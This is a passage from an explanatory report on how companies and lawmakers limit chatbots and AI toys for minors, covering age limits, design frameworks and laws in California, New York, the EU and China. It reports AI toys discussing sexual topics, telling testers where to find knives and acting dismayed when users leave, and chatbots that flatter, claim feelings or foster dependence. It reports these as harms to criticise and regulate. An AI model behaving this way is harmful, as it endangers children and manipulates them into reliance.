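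Gradually lowering the limit makes sense if some users are attached, because it gives them time to adjust. No study described here followed these teenagers afterwards, so it is unclear how many spent more time with friends, grieved for a character or lied about their age to keep access. Researchers could learn a lot by comparing users just under 18 with those just over 18, who are similar in most ways but kept their access.

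Some young people probably moved to other platforms. Techyes' *Character ai under 18 chat ban* reports that Karandeep Anand, the company's chief executive, said an earlier round of restrictions had shrunk its under-18 user base because those users moved to less safe platforms. Anand had an interest in presenting rivals as worse. He also said the company knew only the ages users gave, so some of the missing minors may have stayed by claiming to be adults. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports that when the ban was announced, critics questioned how the company would verify ages and pointed to harms that an age limit wouldn't address.

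In October 2026, Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company reorganise its debts while it continues to operate. The company had also faced years of lawsuits, so the bankruptcy can't be assumed to result from its exclusion of minors. Still, a companion can disappear for reasons unrelated to the person who depends on it.

Other companies have drawn the line in different places:

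| Company | Minors' access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT from 13 | Teen mode by default, no romance or claimed feelings, break reminders, optional parental controls |
| Character.AI | Stories and videos, but no open-ended chat | Age model and outside age checks |
| Meta | Teenagers can use Meta AI | Topic summaries and suicide-risk alerts for parents |
| Google | Gemini for teenagers, and for younger children through accounts that parents manage | Stricter content rules for minors |
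| Anthropic | None in the Claude app, which is for adults | Closes accounts when it finds that a user is under 18 |

In January 2026, Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it prepared a new version. In July it announced that it would alert parents when a teenager's AI chats suggest a risk of suicide (ABC News, *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide*, 2026). In August a New Mexico court ordered Meta to overhaul its safeguards for teenagers, including those for chatbots, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*.

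Because Anthropic excludes minors, it avoids having to design a chatbot for 14-year-olds, but a 14-year-old who lies about their age gets a product meant for adults and may have no special protection. Exclusion therefore depends on age assurance even more than a teen mode does. In December 2025 the company said it was developing a system to detect subtler signs that a user is a minor.

### AI toys for young children

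The maker of a talking teddy bear knows without checking that its user is a young child, so it can build in every limit from the start. Product tests suggest that some makers haven't. Common Sense Media criticised three toys for features that encourage attachment. In November 2025, the US Public Interest Research Group, a consumer organisation, reported that some toys discussed sexual topics in detail, told testers where to find knives or matches, or acted dismayed when a tester wanted to leave.

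One of the worst performers was Kumma, a toy bear that ran on an OpenAI model. OpenAI cut off the maker's access after the report, and the maker withdrew the bear for a time. OpenAI doesn't allow children under 13 to use ChatGPT, but a toy company can put a similar model in a toy for a three-year-old. Rules for a chatbot app therefore do little to protect children who use AI toys unless the AI company also imposes them on its business customers.

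In a study published in 2026, University of Cambridge researchers observed a small group of young children playing with Gabbo, a soft toy containing a chatbot. When one child told Gabbo "I love you", it answered with a stiff reminder about following its guidelines. When another said they were sad, it misheard and cheerfully suggested continuing the fun. It also struggled with pretend play. The sessions were brief and involved only one product, so they can't show how such toys affect children over months.

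The researchers proposed limits on how far toys can encourage children to befriend or confide in them, and advised parents to keep the toys in shared rooms. Common Sense Media recommends no AI companion toys for children aged five and under. The Gabbo replies show why a ban on friendship talk is not enough by itself. A better answer to "I love you" might be "That's a kind thing to say. Who else do you love?" This claims no feeling in return and turns the child's attention back to people without making the child feel told off.

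### Three frameworks for designers

Several groups have tried to combine such limits into general guidance. Nomisha Kurian's 2024 paper on the "empathy gap" offers 28 questions for teachers, parents, developers and policymakers to ask about a chatbot. They include how well it interprets children's speech, whether it has filters and monitoring, and whether it encourages a child to seek help from a responsible adult. UNICEF, the United Nations agency for children, bases its guidance for governments and companies on children's rights. Its requirements include safety, privacy, fairness, transparency and the inclusion of children in decisions about AI.

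Neugnot-Cerioli's synthesis is narrower, covering only 13- to 18-year-olds and chatbots that behave like people. It draws on expert consultations, a two-day workshop with companies and child specialists, and a discussion at the Paris Peace Forum in October 2025. Participants agreed on seven rules for chatbots that under-18s use:

1. No sexual or romantic framing, including in role-play.
2. No encouragement of over-reliance or exclusivity, as in "only I understand you".
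3. No ambiguity about being an AI.
4. No constant agreement that takes the place of honest feedback.
5. Cautious replies when the chatbot knows little about the situation.
6. A structured response to disclosures such as self-harm, with a clear route to human help.
7. No tricks that discourage leaving or encourage habitual use.

The frameworks overlap a good deal, including on privacy and access to human help, but they would lead a designer to different choices. Kurian's main concern is that a chatbot may fail to recognise what a child feels. A company that addressed only this concern might build a chatbot that responds to sadness with great sensitivity, which would make it more attractive as a confidant. The synthesis treats strong emotional alignment as a risk in itself. A reply such as "That sounds hard. Is there someone at home you can tell?" would satisfy both, but the workshop participants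 couldn't agree on where empathy begins to encourage dependence.

They also disagreed about whether a chatbot may use phrases such as "I want to help", whether a fictional character may describe physical sensations, and whether companions and general-purpose chatbots need the same rules. UNICEF's emphasis on inclusion fits poorly with a complete ban on minors, and its emphasis on privacy fits poorly with detailed age checks. Neugnot-Cerioli also thinks adolescents should have access to AI, as long as companies stop giving them products designed for adults.

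None of the three frameworks is based on a trial showing that a chatbot that follows it leaves children better off. In the workshop, groups wrote two replies to the teenager with the jealous friend. Both gave nearly the same advice, but one was plain and the other included "I went through jealousy in friendships at your age" and "I'm here with you". Participants consistently considered the second riskier, but they were adults, the replies were written to illustrate the difference, and no teenager used either version.

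Neugnot-Cerioli acknowledges that this work doesn't establish long-term effects. The synthesis also describes Kim and colleagues' experiment as independent support for its premises, but Pilyoung Kim contributed to the synthesis and spoke at the workshop. This doesn't weaken the experiment, but it makes the support less independent than described. Company involvement makes the seven rules more likely to be practical, but it may also help explain why they include no firm limit on conversation length.

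## What laws require of chatbot design for minors

Companies adopted most of their limits on chatbots for minors voluntarily and can drop them when they cost too much. Lawmakers are now making some of these limits compulsory, although many of the new duties have yet to begin. In early December 2026, the main rules stood as follows:

| Rule | Status | Main demands for minors |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 2025 companion law | In force | Reminders at least every three hours that the user is talking to an AI (for users of any age) |
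| California's SB 243 | In force since 1 January 2026 | AI disclosure, break reminders, measures against sexual content |
| China's measures on human-like AI | In force since 15 July 2026 | No virtual partners or relatives |
| New York's S9051-B | Adopted, in force from 1 January 2027 | No claimed feelings, flattery or simulated relationships |
| California's SB 1119 | Adopted, most duties from 1 July 2027 | Age assurance, risk assessment, audits, protective default settings |
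| EU KIDS Act | Proposed on 17 September 2026 | No designs likely to cause emotional dependence, no reuse of old conversations by default |
| Federal bills in the United States | Proposed | Varied, including parental controls and risk assessments |

### California's move from reminders to risk assessments

SB 243 was the first American chatbot law with protections specifically for minors, according to *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* by the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that studies data protection and AI policy. The law requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI and to follow a protocol when users mention suicide or self-harm. When a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them every three hours to take a break and take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit content. People injured by a violation can sue.

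The break reminder affects few children. A girl who talks to a character for an hour every night may become very attached to it without ever reaching the third hour. The reminder's effect on children who do see it is also uncertain.

In September 2026, California replaced the rules for minors with a much longer list. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, explain that under the new law, SB 1119, companies that let children use their chatbots will have to:

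- assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, and explain how they have reduced them
- publish a child safety policy and undergo independent audits
- refer children in crisis to help, and if there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line
- turn off push notifications and memory of past conversations by default.

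According to a press release from the California State Senate, the default settings also include time limits, and only a parent can change the defaults. This would prevent teenagers from undoing protections on their own, as some products allow. It would also prevent a 17-year-old whose parent is uninterested from turning on a useful feature.

Both Californian laws define a companion chatbot by what it can do rather than how a company advertises it. To qualify, a chatbot must give human-like responses, be "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and be able to sustain a relationship over several conversations. Eichen and Leong therefore expect the law to cover some general-purpose chatbots. The law exempts customer service bots, certain video game bots and stand-alone voice assistants, even though more than a quarter of the Scottish pupils surveyed about such assistants thought the assistants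 had feelings.

SB 243's rules for minors apply only when a company knows a user is a minor, which gives the company little reason to find out. SB 1119 requires the company to either determine every user's age or give all users the protections meant for children. For apps, the company will mainly rely on a signal from the phone's operating system that places the user in one of four age groups. The signal will be wrong if someone entered a false age when setting up the phone. For chatbots on the web, proposed regulations would not accept a user's stated age but would allow methods such as facial analysis or checking an identity document.

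A company that identifies and excludes minors avoids nearly all the other duties. For a small company, this may be much cheaper than risk assessments and audits, so a law about making chatbots suitable for children could lead some companies to stop serving children.

### New York's list of forbidden outputs

New York regulates what a chatbot writes. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which the governor signed on 28 October, defines twelve "unsafe" features that companies may not offer to under-18s. Several have little to do with attachment, such as sexually explicit output or encouragement of self-harm. Those that concern relationships include:

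- suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or has human emotions
- implying a personal or professional relationship with the user, or the role of an authority figure
- presenting output as the chatbot's own opinions, or making emotional appeals
- flattery and sycophancy
- unsolicited questions or comments about the user's emotions
- encouraging the user to keep conversations secret, withdraw from others or avoid seeking help.

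The law applies to any generative AI system that people can talk to and that gives ongoing, adaptive responses, so it covers general-purpose chatbots as well as companions. Companies must also withhold the twelve features from anyone whose age they have not checked, including adults. They can take a user's word that they are under 18, but not that they are an adult.

Under this law, "I'm here for you" would be hard to defend, since it implies a personal relationship. But the list also covers output that few people would object to. A history app that let a 12-year-old interview Julius Caesar would be presenting its chatbot as a human character, and a program that introduced itself as "your maths tutor" might be implying a professional relationship. The law exempts tools for research or technical assistance if they cannot discuss anything else, which could cover a narrow tutoring program but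 not ChatGPT.

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum says several categories in New York's ban are broad or undefined, making it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (ABC News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026). *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) includes an example from the forum in which a chatbot tells a child "I'm proud of you for telling me that". The chatbot may be encouraging the child or breaking the rule on flattery.

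Better drafting could solve only part of the problem, because readers often disagree about such wording, as the human raters in Ibrahim and colleagues' study did about empathy. A ban on chatbots claiming to have had a childhood would be easier to enforce consistently.

The vagueness could be expensive for companies, because the state's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and the definition covers features that produce forbidden output "at any point" in a conversation. If a company's chatbot sent New York's minors a million replies a day and 99.99% were acceptable, 100 would still be unacceptable. If a court counted each of those as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $2.5 million a day. Courts may well interpret the law less strictly, and the attorney general can issue regulations to clarify it. In the meantime, a cautious company might make its chatbot colder than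 legislators intended.

### What Article 14 of the EU KIDS Act would ban

In May 2026, the European Union had no law specifically about AI companions, although Negreiro and Anaç (2026) noted that its general laws on AI, online platforms and personal data could cover them. The KIDS Act, which the European Commission proposed in September, would fill this gap if the European Parliament and the member states' governments approve it. Article 14 contains its main rules for chatbots that minors can use.

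The central rule in Article 14 of the EU Kids Act targets features and behaviour that simulate a relationship between people in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. The legal wording is narrower. As Roeingh explains, Article 14 does not ban companionship or emotional engagement, so a provider could argue that its friendly chatbot character comforts children without making them dependent.

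The article also imposes three more specific duties:

- **Memory.** By default, a chatbot may not use information from a minor's earlier conversations, except where this is necessary for safety.
- **Risk assessment.** The provider must assess risks before releasing the chatbot and keep monitoring them afterwards. Micro and small enterprises are exempt from the later monitoring.
- **Embedded chatbots.** A social network, video platform or game may not switch on a chatbot automatically, display it prominently or encourage minors to use it. Opting out must be easy.

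The rule on embedded chatbots is the easiest to check, since an inspector can open an app with a child's account and see where the chatbot appears. It could also affect many children who never sought out a companion chatbot. In the French survey, more 11- and 12-year-olds regularly used AI inside social media than used companion apps.

The proposal defines AI companions and general conversational chatbots separately but gives both the same duties. This avoids arguments about which category applies when a child uses a homework assistant for comfort. Roeingh identifies a gap in Article 14, which does not expressly cover how companies train their models. A provider could remove a "best friend" setting and still have a chatbot that is affectionate because of its training. The ban on "system behaviors" would probably cover that affection, but the provider would first have to notice it.

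### Which age limits cover chatbots

News reports about European age limits mention 13, 15 and 16, partly because they describe different documents. *The Commission unveils its EU Kids Act on Thursday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that, three days before the Commission published its proposal, the Commission's expert panel favoured 13 and France favoured 15. The proposal uses both ages. Children under 13 could generally not have accounts on certain social networks and video platforms, 13- and 14-year-olds could have limited accounts under a parent's supervision, and those aged 15 and over could open their own.

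LaCasse's *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act* describes a ban for under-13s, while the European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* emphasises that children under 15 could not open accounts independently. Reports that mention only one of these thresholds are therefore incomplete.

These limits do not apply to chatbots. According to Galissaire, a child under 13 could use a chatbot or AI companion if a parent enabled and controlled access. A European Parliament committee report called for a minimum age of 16 for both social media and AI companions, unless parents consent (European Parliament's *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors*). The full Parliament passed a resolution on protecting minors in November 2025, by 483 votes to 82 (European Parliament's *Protection of minors online* (2025)), but such resolutions are not law.

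Galissaire questions why an 11-year-old could not have a social media account but could have an AI companion with a parent's permission. Among French 11- and 12-year-olds who use generative AI, 14% say they confide in it. There may be good reasons to restrict chatbots less than social media. For example, a chatbot doesn't expose a child to messages from strangers, and a ban would also stop a 12-year-old from getting help with fractions. But this argument is stronger for general-purpose chatbots than for products designed to be friends, and Article 14 treats the two alike.

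### Different rules on memory

All three of these new Western measures restrict memory, but they would affect a child at risk differently. If a 14-year-old disclosed suicidal thoughts on Monday and asked for help giving away her things on Tuesday, the European proposal's safety exception would let the chatbot use Monday's conversation. In California, the chatbot's memory would be off unless a parent had turned it on.

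New York's law bars a chatbot from using information about a minor's health, well-being or personal matters that is more than twelve hours old or comes from an earlier session. The law contains no exception for safety. If a girl disclosed something personal on Monday and made a request on Tuesday, the law, read literally, would forbid the chatbot to connect the two. Asking her how she feels might also break the rule against unsolicited questions about emotions, if nothing in her new message prompted the question.

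The Future of Privacy Forum and Brinsa both describe a more ordinary example. A child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar that contains peanuts. The chatbot may have to answer without using what the child said about the allergy. It could still tell every child who asks about the bar that it contains peanuts, which is probably better than a warning that depends on memory. But for the girl, a general warning would be less useful than an answer that uses what she wrote on Monday. New York's lawmakers could fix this with a short exception like the European one.

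### China's attempt to catch dependence during use

In April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China (the country's internet regulator) and four other agencies adopted interim measures on AI services that imitate human personality and interact with users emotionally. The measures, which took effect in July, forbid companies from offering minors virtual partners or relatives. Like New York's rules, the ban targets a type of relationship, so a regulator doesn't have to show that a particular child has become dependent.

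The regulator's draft of December 2025 took a different approach to dependence in users of all ages. It would have barred providers from designing services to replace social contact, control users psychologically or induce addiction. Providers would also have had to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence during use, and intervene when they found extreme emotions or addiction. They would have had to show a pop-up suggesting a break after two hours of continuous use, and let users leave companion services without obstruction.

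The draft required a guardian's consent before a service could provide emotional companionship to a minor. Guardians would have been able to receive risk alerts, see a summary of the child's use, block particular characters and limit time and spending. If a provider suspected a user was a minor, it would have had to switch the account to a special mode and let the user appeal.

A provider that monitors for dependence during use does not have to predict it, but monitoring requires analysing the child's private conversations. It also requires a reliable sign of dependence. Time spent is a poor indicator, and a child who is ashamed of the habit may not answer questions about it honestly.

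### Other American states and Congress

The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts about 126 chatbot bills in 37 American states this year. Colorado has passed a law requiring age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service, and Eichen and Leong expect the methods that satisfy it to meet California's requirements too. Design rules are harder to reconcile, because a chatbot that takes the reasonable precautions California requires can still produce a sentence that New York forbids.

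A federal law could impose one standard, but none of the main bills in Congress has passed:

| Bill | Introduced or presented | What it would require |
|---|---|---|
| Youth AI Privacy Act (Senate) | March 2026 | AI disclosure, limits on minors' data, no targeted advertising, no features designed for compulsive use |
| CHATBOT Act (Senate) | April 2026 | Parental controls |
| SAFE KIDS Act (Senate) | June 2026 | Risk assessment before launch, before major updates and every year |
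| House Democrats' bill | July 2026 | No harmful design features for minors, regular assessment of emotional dependence |

Congress.wiki's *Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) records no progress on the bill after the day it was introduced. The bill's text, from the U.S. Congress, includes a finding that safeguards weaken in long conversations, although the duties in the summary focus on data, advertising and compulsive use. *Protecting Children from Harmful AI Chatbots* (2026), from the Office of Senator Curtis, summarises the SAFE KIDS Act. Whitford (2026) describes the House bill, the only one of the four bills whose summary specifically mentions assessing emotional dependence.

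Another Senate bill, which would restrict children's use of chatbots, cleared committee by 22 votes to 0, according to eWeek's *CHATBOT Act Would Force AI Vendors to Build Parental Controls*. The vote shows interest from both parties, but the bill still needs approval from the full Senate, the House and the president. Any bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

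### How a company could prove that dependence is unlikely

An expert report for the European Commission in July recommended that companies should have to show their services are safe for minors, according to MLex's *Under-13s shouldn’t be allowed unsupervised social media use, report for EU says* (2026). To test whether a chatbot will give instructions for making a weapon, a company can ask it for them thousands of times. Dependence is harder to test for, because it may develop over months of conversations in which no single reply looks harmful. Roeingh gives the example of a companion chatbot that remembers a child was lonely, says it missed them and invites them back whenever they feel misunderstood.

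The word "likely" is ambiguous. If a chatbot makes 1% of its teenage users dependent within six months, dependence is unlikely for any particular teenager, but a company with a million teenage users should expect 10,000 cases. Regulators would have to decide whether the law concerns the risk to a typical child, the number of children harmed or the risk to the most vulnerable children. The same design may also affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently.

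Even with a clear definition, the company would need a large trial. If it followed 300 teenagers for six months and none became dependent, the true rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as 1%. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a design that makes 2% of teenagers dependent from one that makes 1% dependent, it would need about 2,300 in each group. The largest chatbot trial described earlier had 981 adults and lasted four weeks.

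Such a trial would also raise ethical problems, because some teenagers would have to use a design that the researchers suspected of causing dependence. An ethics committee might insist on excluding those who were depressed or very lonely, the teenagers the rule is most meant to protect. The company might also have replaced the model before the results arrived. If each new version needed its own six-month trial, children would either wait half a year for improvements, including safety fixes, or use a version that nobody had tested for this risk.

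Before release, a company can still test whether its chatbot pleads with users to stay, claims to miss them, presents itself as irreplaceable or discourages a simulated child from talking to a parent. These behaviors plausibly encourage dependence, and a company that finds them has no good excuse for leaving them in. Passing the tests does not rule out dependence, because a polite, always available chatbot might still become a lonely child's only confidant.

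The rest of the evidence has to come from real use. A company could release a change to a small, randomly chosen share of teenage users, question them and a comparison group about signs of dependence over several months, and withdraw the change if the two groups' answers diverged. Medicines regulators similarly require trials before approval and watch for rare side effects afterwards. The KIDS Act's duty to keep monitoring fits this approach, but its exemption for small enterprises is hard to justify, because a company with 40 employees can rent a language model and offer a companion chatbot to a great many children.

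California avoids part of the problem by requiring companies to assess and reduce risks, rather than prove that a harm won't occur. An auditor can check whether a company has done this. But the requirement may not cover dependence well. The harms to assess include severe psychological harm, and many dependent teenagers may be unhappy without reaching that threshold. The California State Assembly analysed a version of the bill that referred to harm that was "reasonably foreseeable" to a "reasonable child". If courts apply a similar test, a company could argue that its chatbot wouldn't have harmed an ordinary child, even if it harmed an unusually lonely one.

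Under New York's approach, a regulator has to show only what the chatbot wrote and does not need to prove dependence. This makes enforcement simpler, but lawmakers had to guess which outputs cause harm. Nobody has shown that banning flattery or first-person opinions reduces dependence in teenagers. The case for a ban is stronger when the wording is itself misleading or manipulative, as when a chatbot claims to have had a childhood or makes a child feel guilty for leaving.

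### Objections to the new laws

Ambrose, writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank in Washington, argues that policymakers should start with parents. Families differ in what they consider suitable and what their children need, so good parental controls can fit them better than a ban or general content restrictions. A parent could let a mature 15-year-old use a chatbot for creative writing but turn off its memory for a younger brother who has become attached to it. Ambrose considers the federal CHATBOT Act flawed but approves of its emphasis on parents.

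Parental controls work best for children whose parents know which chatbots they use and have time to adjust the settings. In the French survey, only 32% of parents felt sufficiently supported in helping their children with generative AI, and 42% said they received no support. Galissaire concludes that the main responsibility should stay with the companies. A law can combine both approaches by banning chatbot messages that make users feel guilty for leaving, which no family needs, and letting parents decide questions such as bedtime or creative writing.

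Ambrose's objection to age verification applies most directly to the laws in California and New York, which make adults prove their age to get an unrestricted chatbot. New York reduces the privacy risk by requiring companies to use the information only to check age, delete it immediately and offer at least one method that needs no government document or keeps the user anonymous. These conditions are sensible, but adults have to trust the company to follow them. An incorrect age check could also cut a teenager off from help or give a child the unrestricted chatbot.

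Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, says New York's law could force companies to restrict tutoring and homework tools, and that the law's vague wording raises free-speech concerns, as Brinsa reports. The group's members have a financial interest in weaker rules, but the law's wording supports part of the complaint. A tutor that remembers a pupil panics during tests could help the pupil prepare, but the law would stop it from using that information the next day. Companies could keep most of a tutor's value by having it remember which kinds of problem a pupil gets wrong, which is much less personal. The attorney general could reassure companies by confirming that the law allows this.

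Others want stronger rules. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (2026) supports the proposal but asks for clearer definitions and independent verification of companies' claims, since a company that assesses its own chatbot chooses the questions and how to judge the answers. California already plans independent audits. But an auditor can confirm that a company ran its tests without knowing whether they predict dependence, so regulators also need to fund studies that compare test results with what later happens to children.

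### Early signs of compliance

Most of these laws are too new to judge. OpenAI's teen mode already has several features that the new rules require, including break reminders and bans on romance and on claiming to have feelings. But the company introduced it while facing lawsuits as well as legislation, so its launch can't be credited to any one law.

A test by the Youth AI Safety Institute suggests that compliance may be hard, since accounts stayed in the adult version even after testers gave their age as 13. The testers were not checking for violations of SB 243, and it is up to the courts to decide whether a company "knows" a user's age because the user typed it. SB 1119 will make that question less important, since a company that hasn't determined a user's age will have to apply the protections anyway.

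Eight states sued OpenAI in October under existing consumer protection laws, accusing it of harming children and deceiving adults, according to ABC News. Such cases can force a company to hand over internal records, which could show whether it tested whether users became dependent on its chatbot and what it did with the results.
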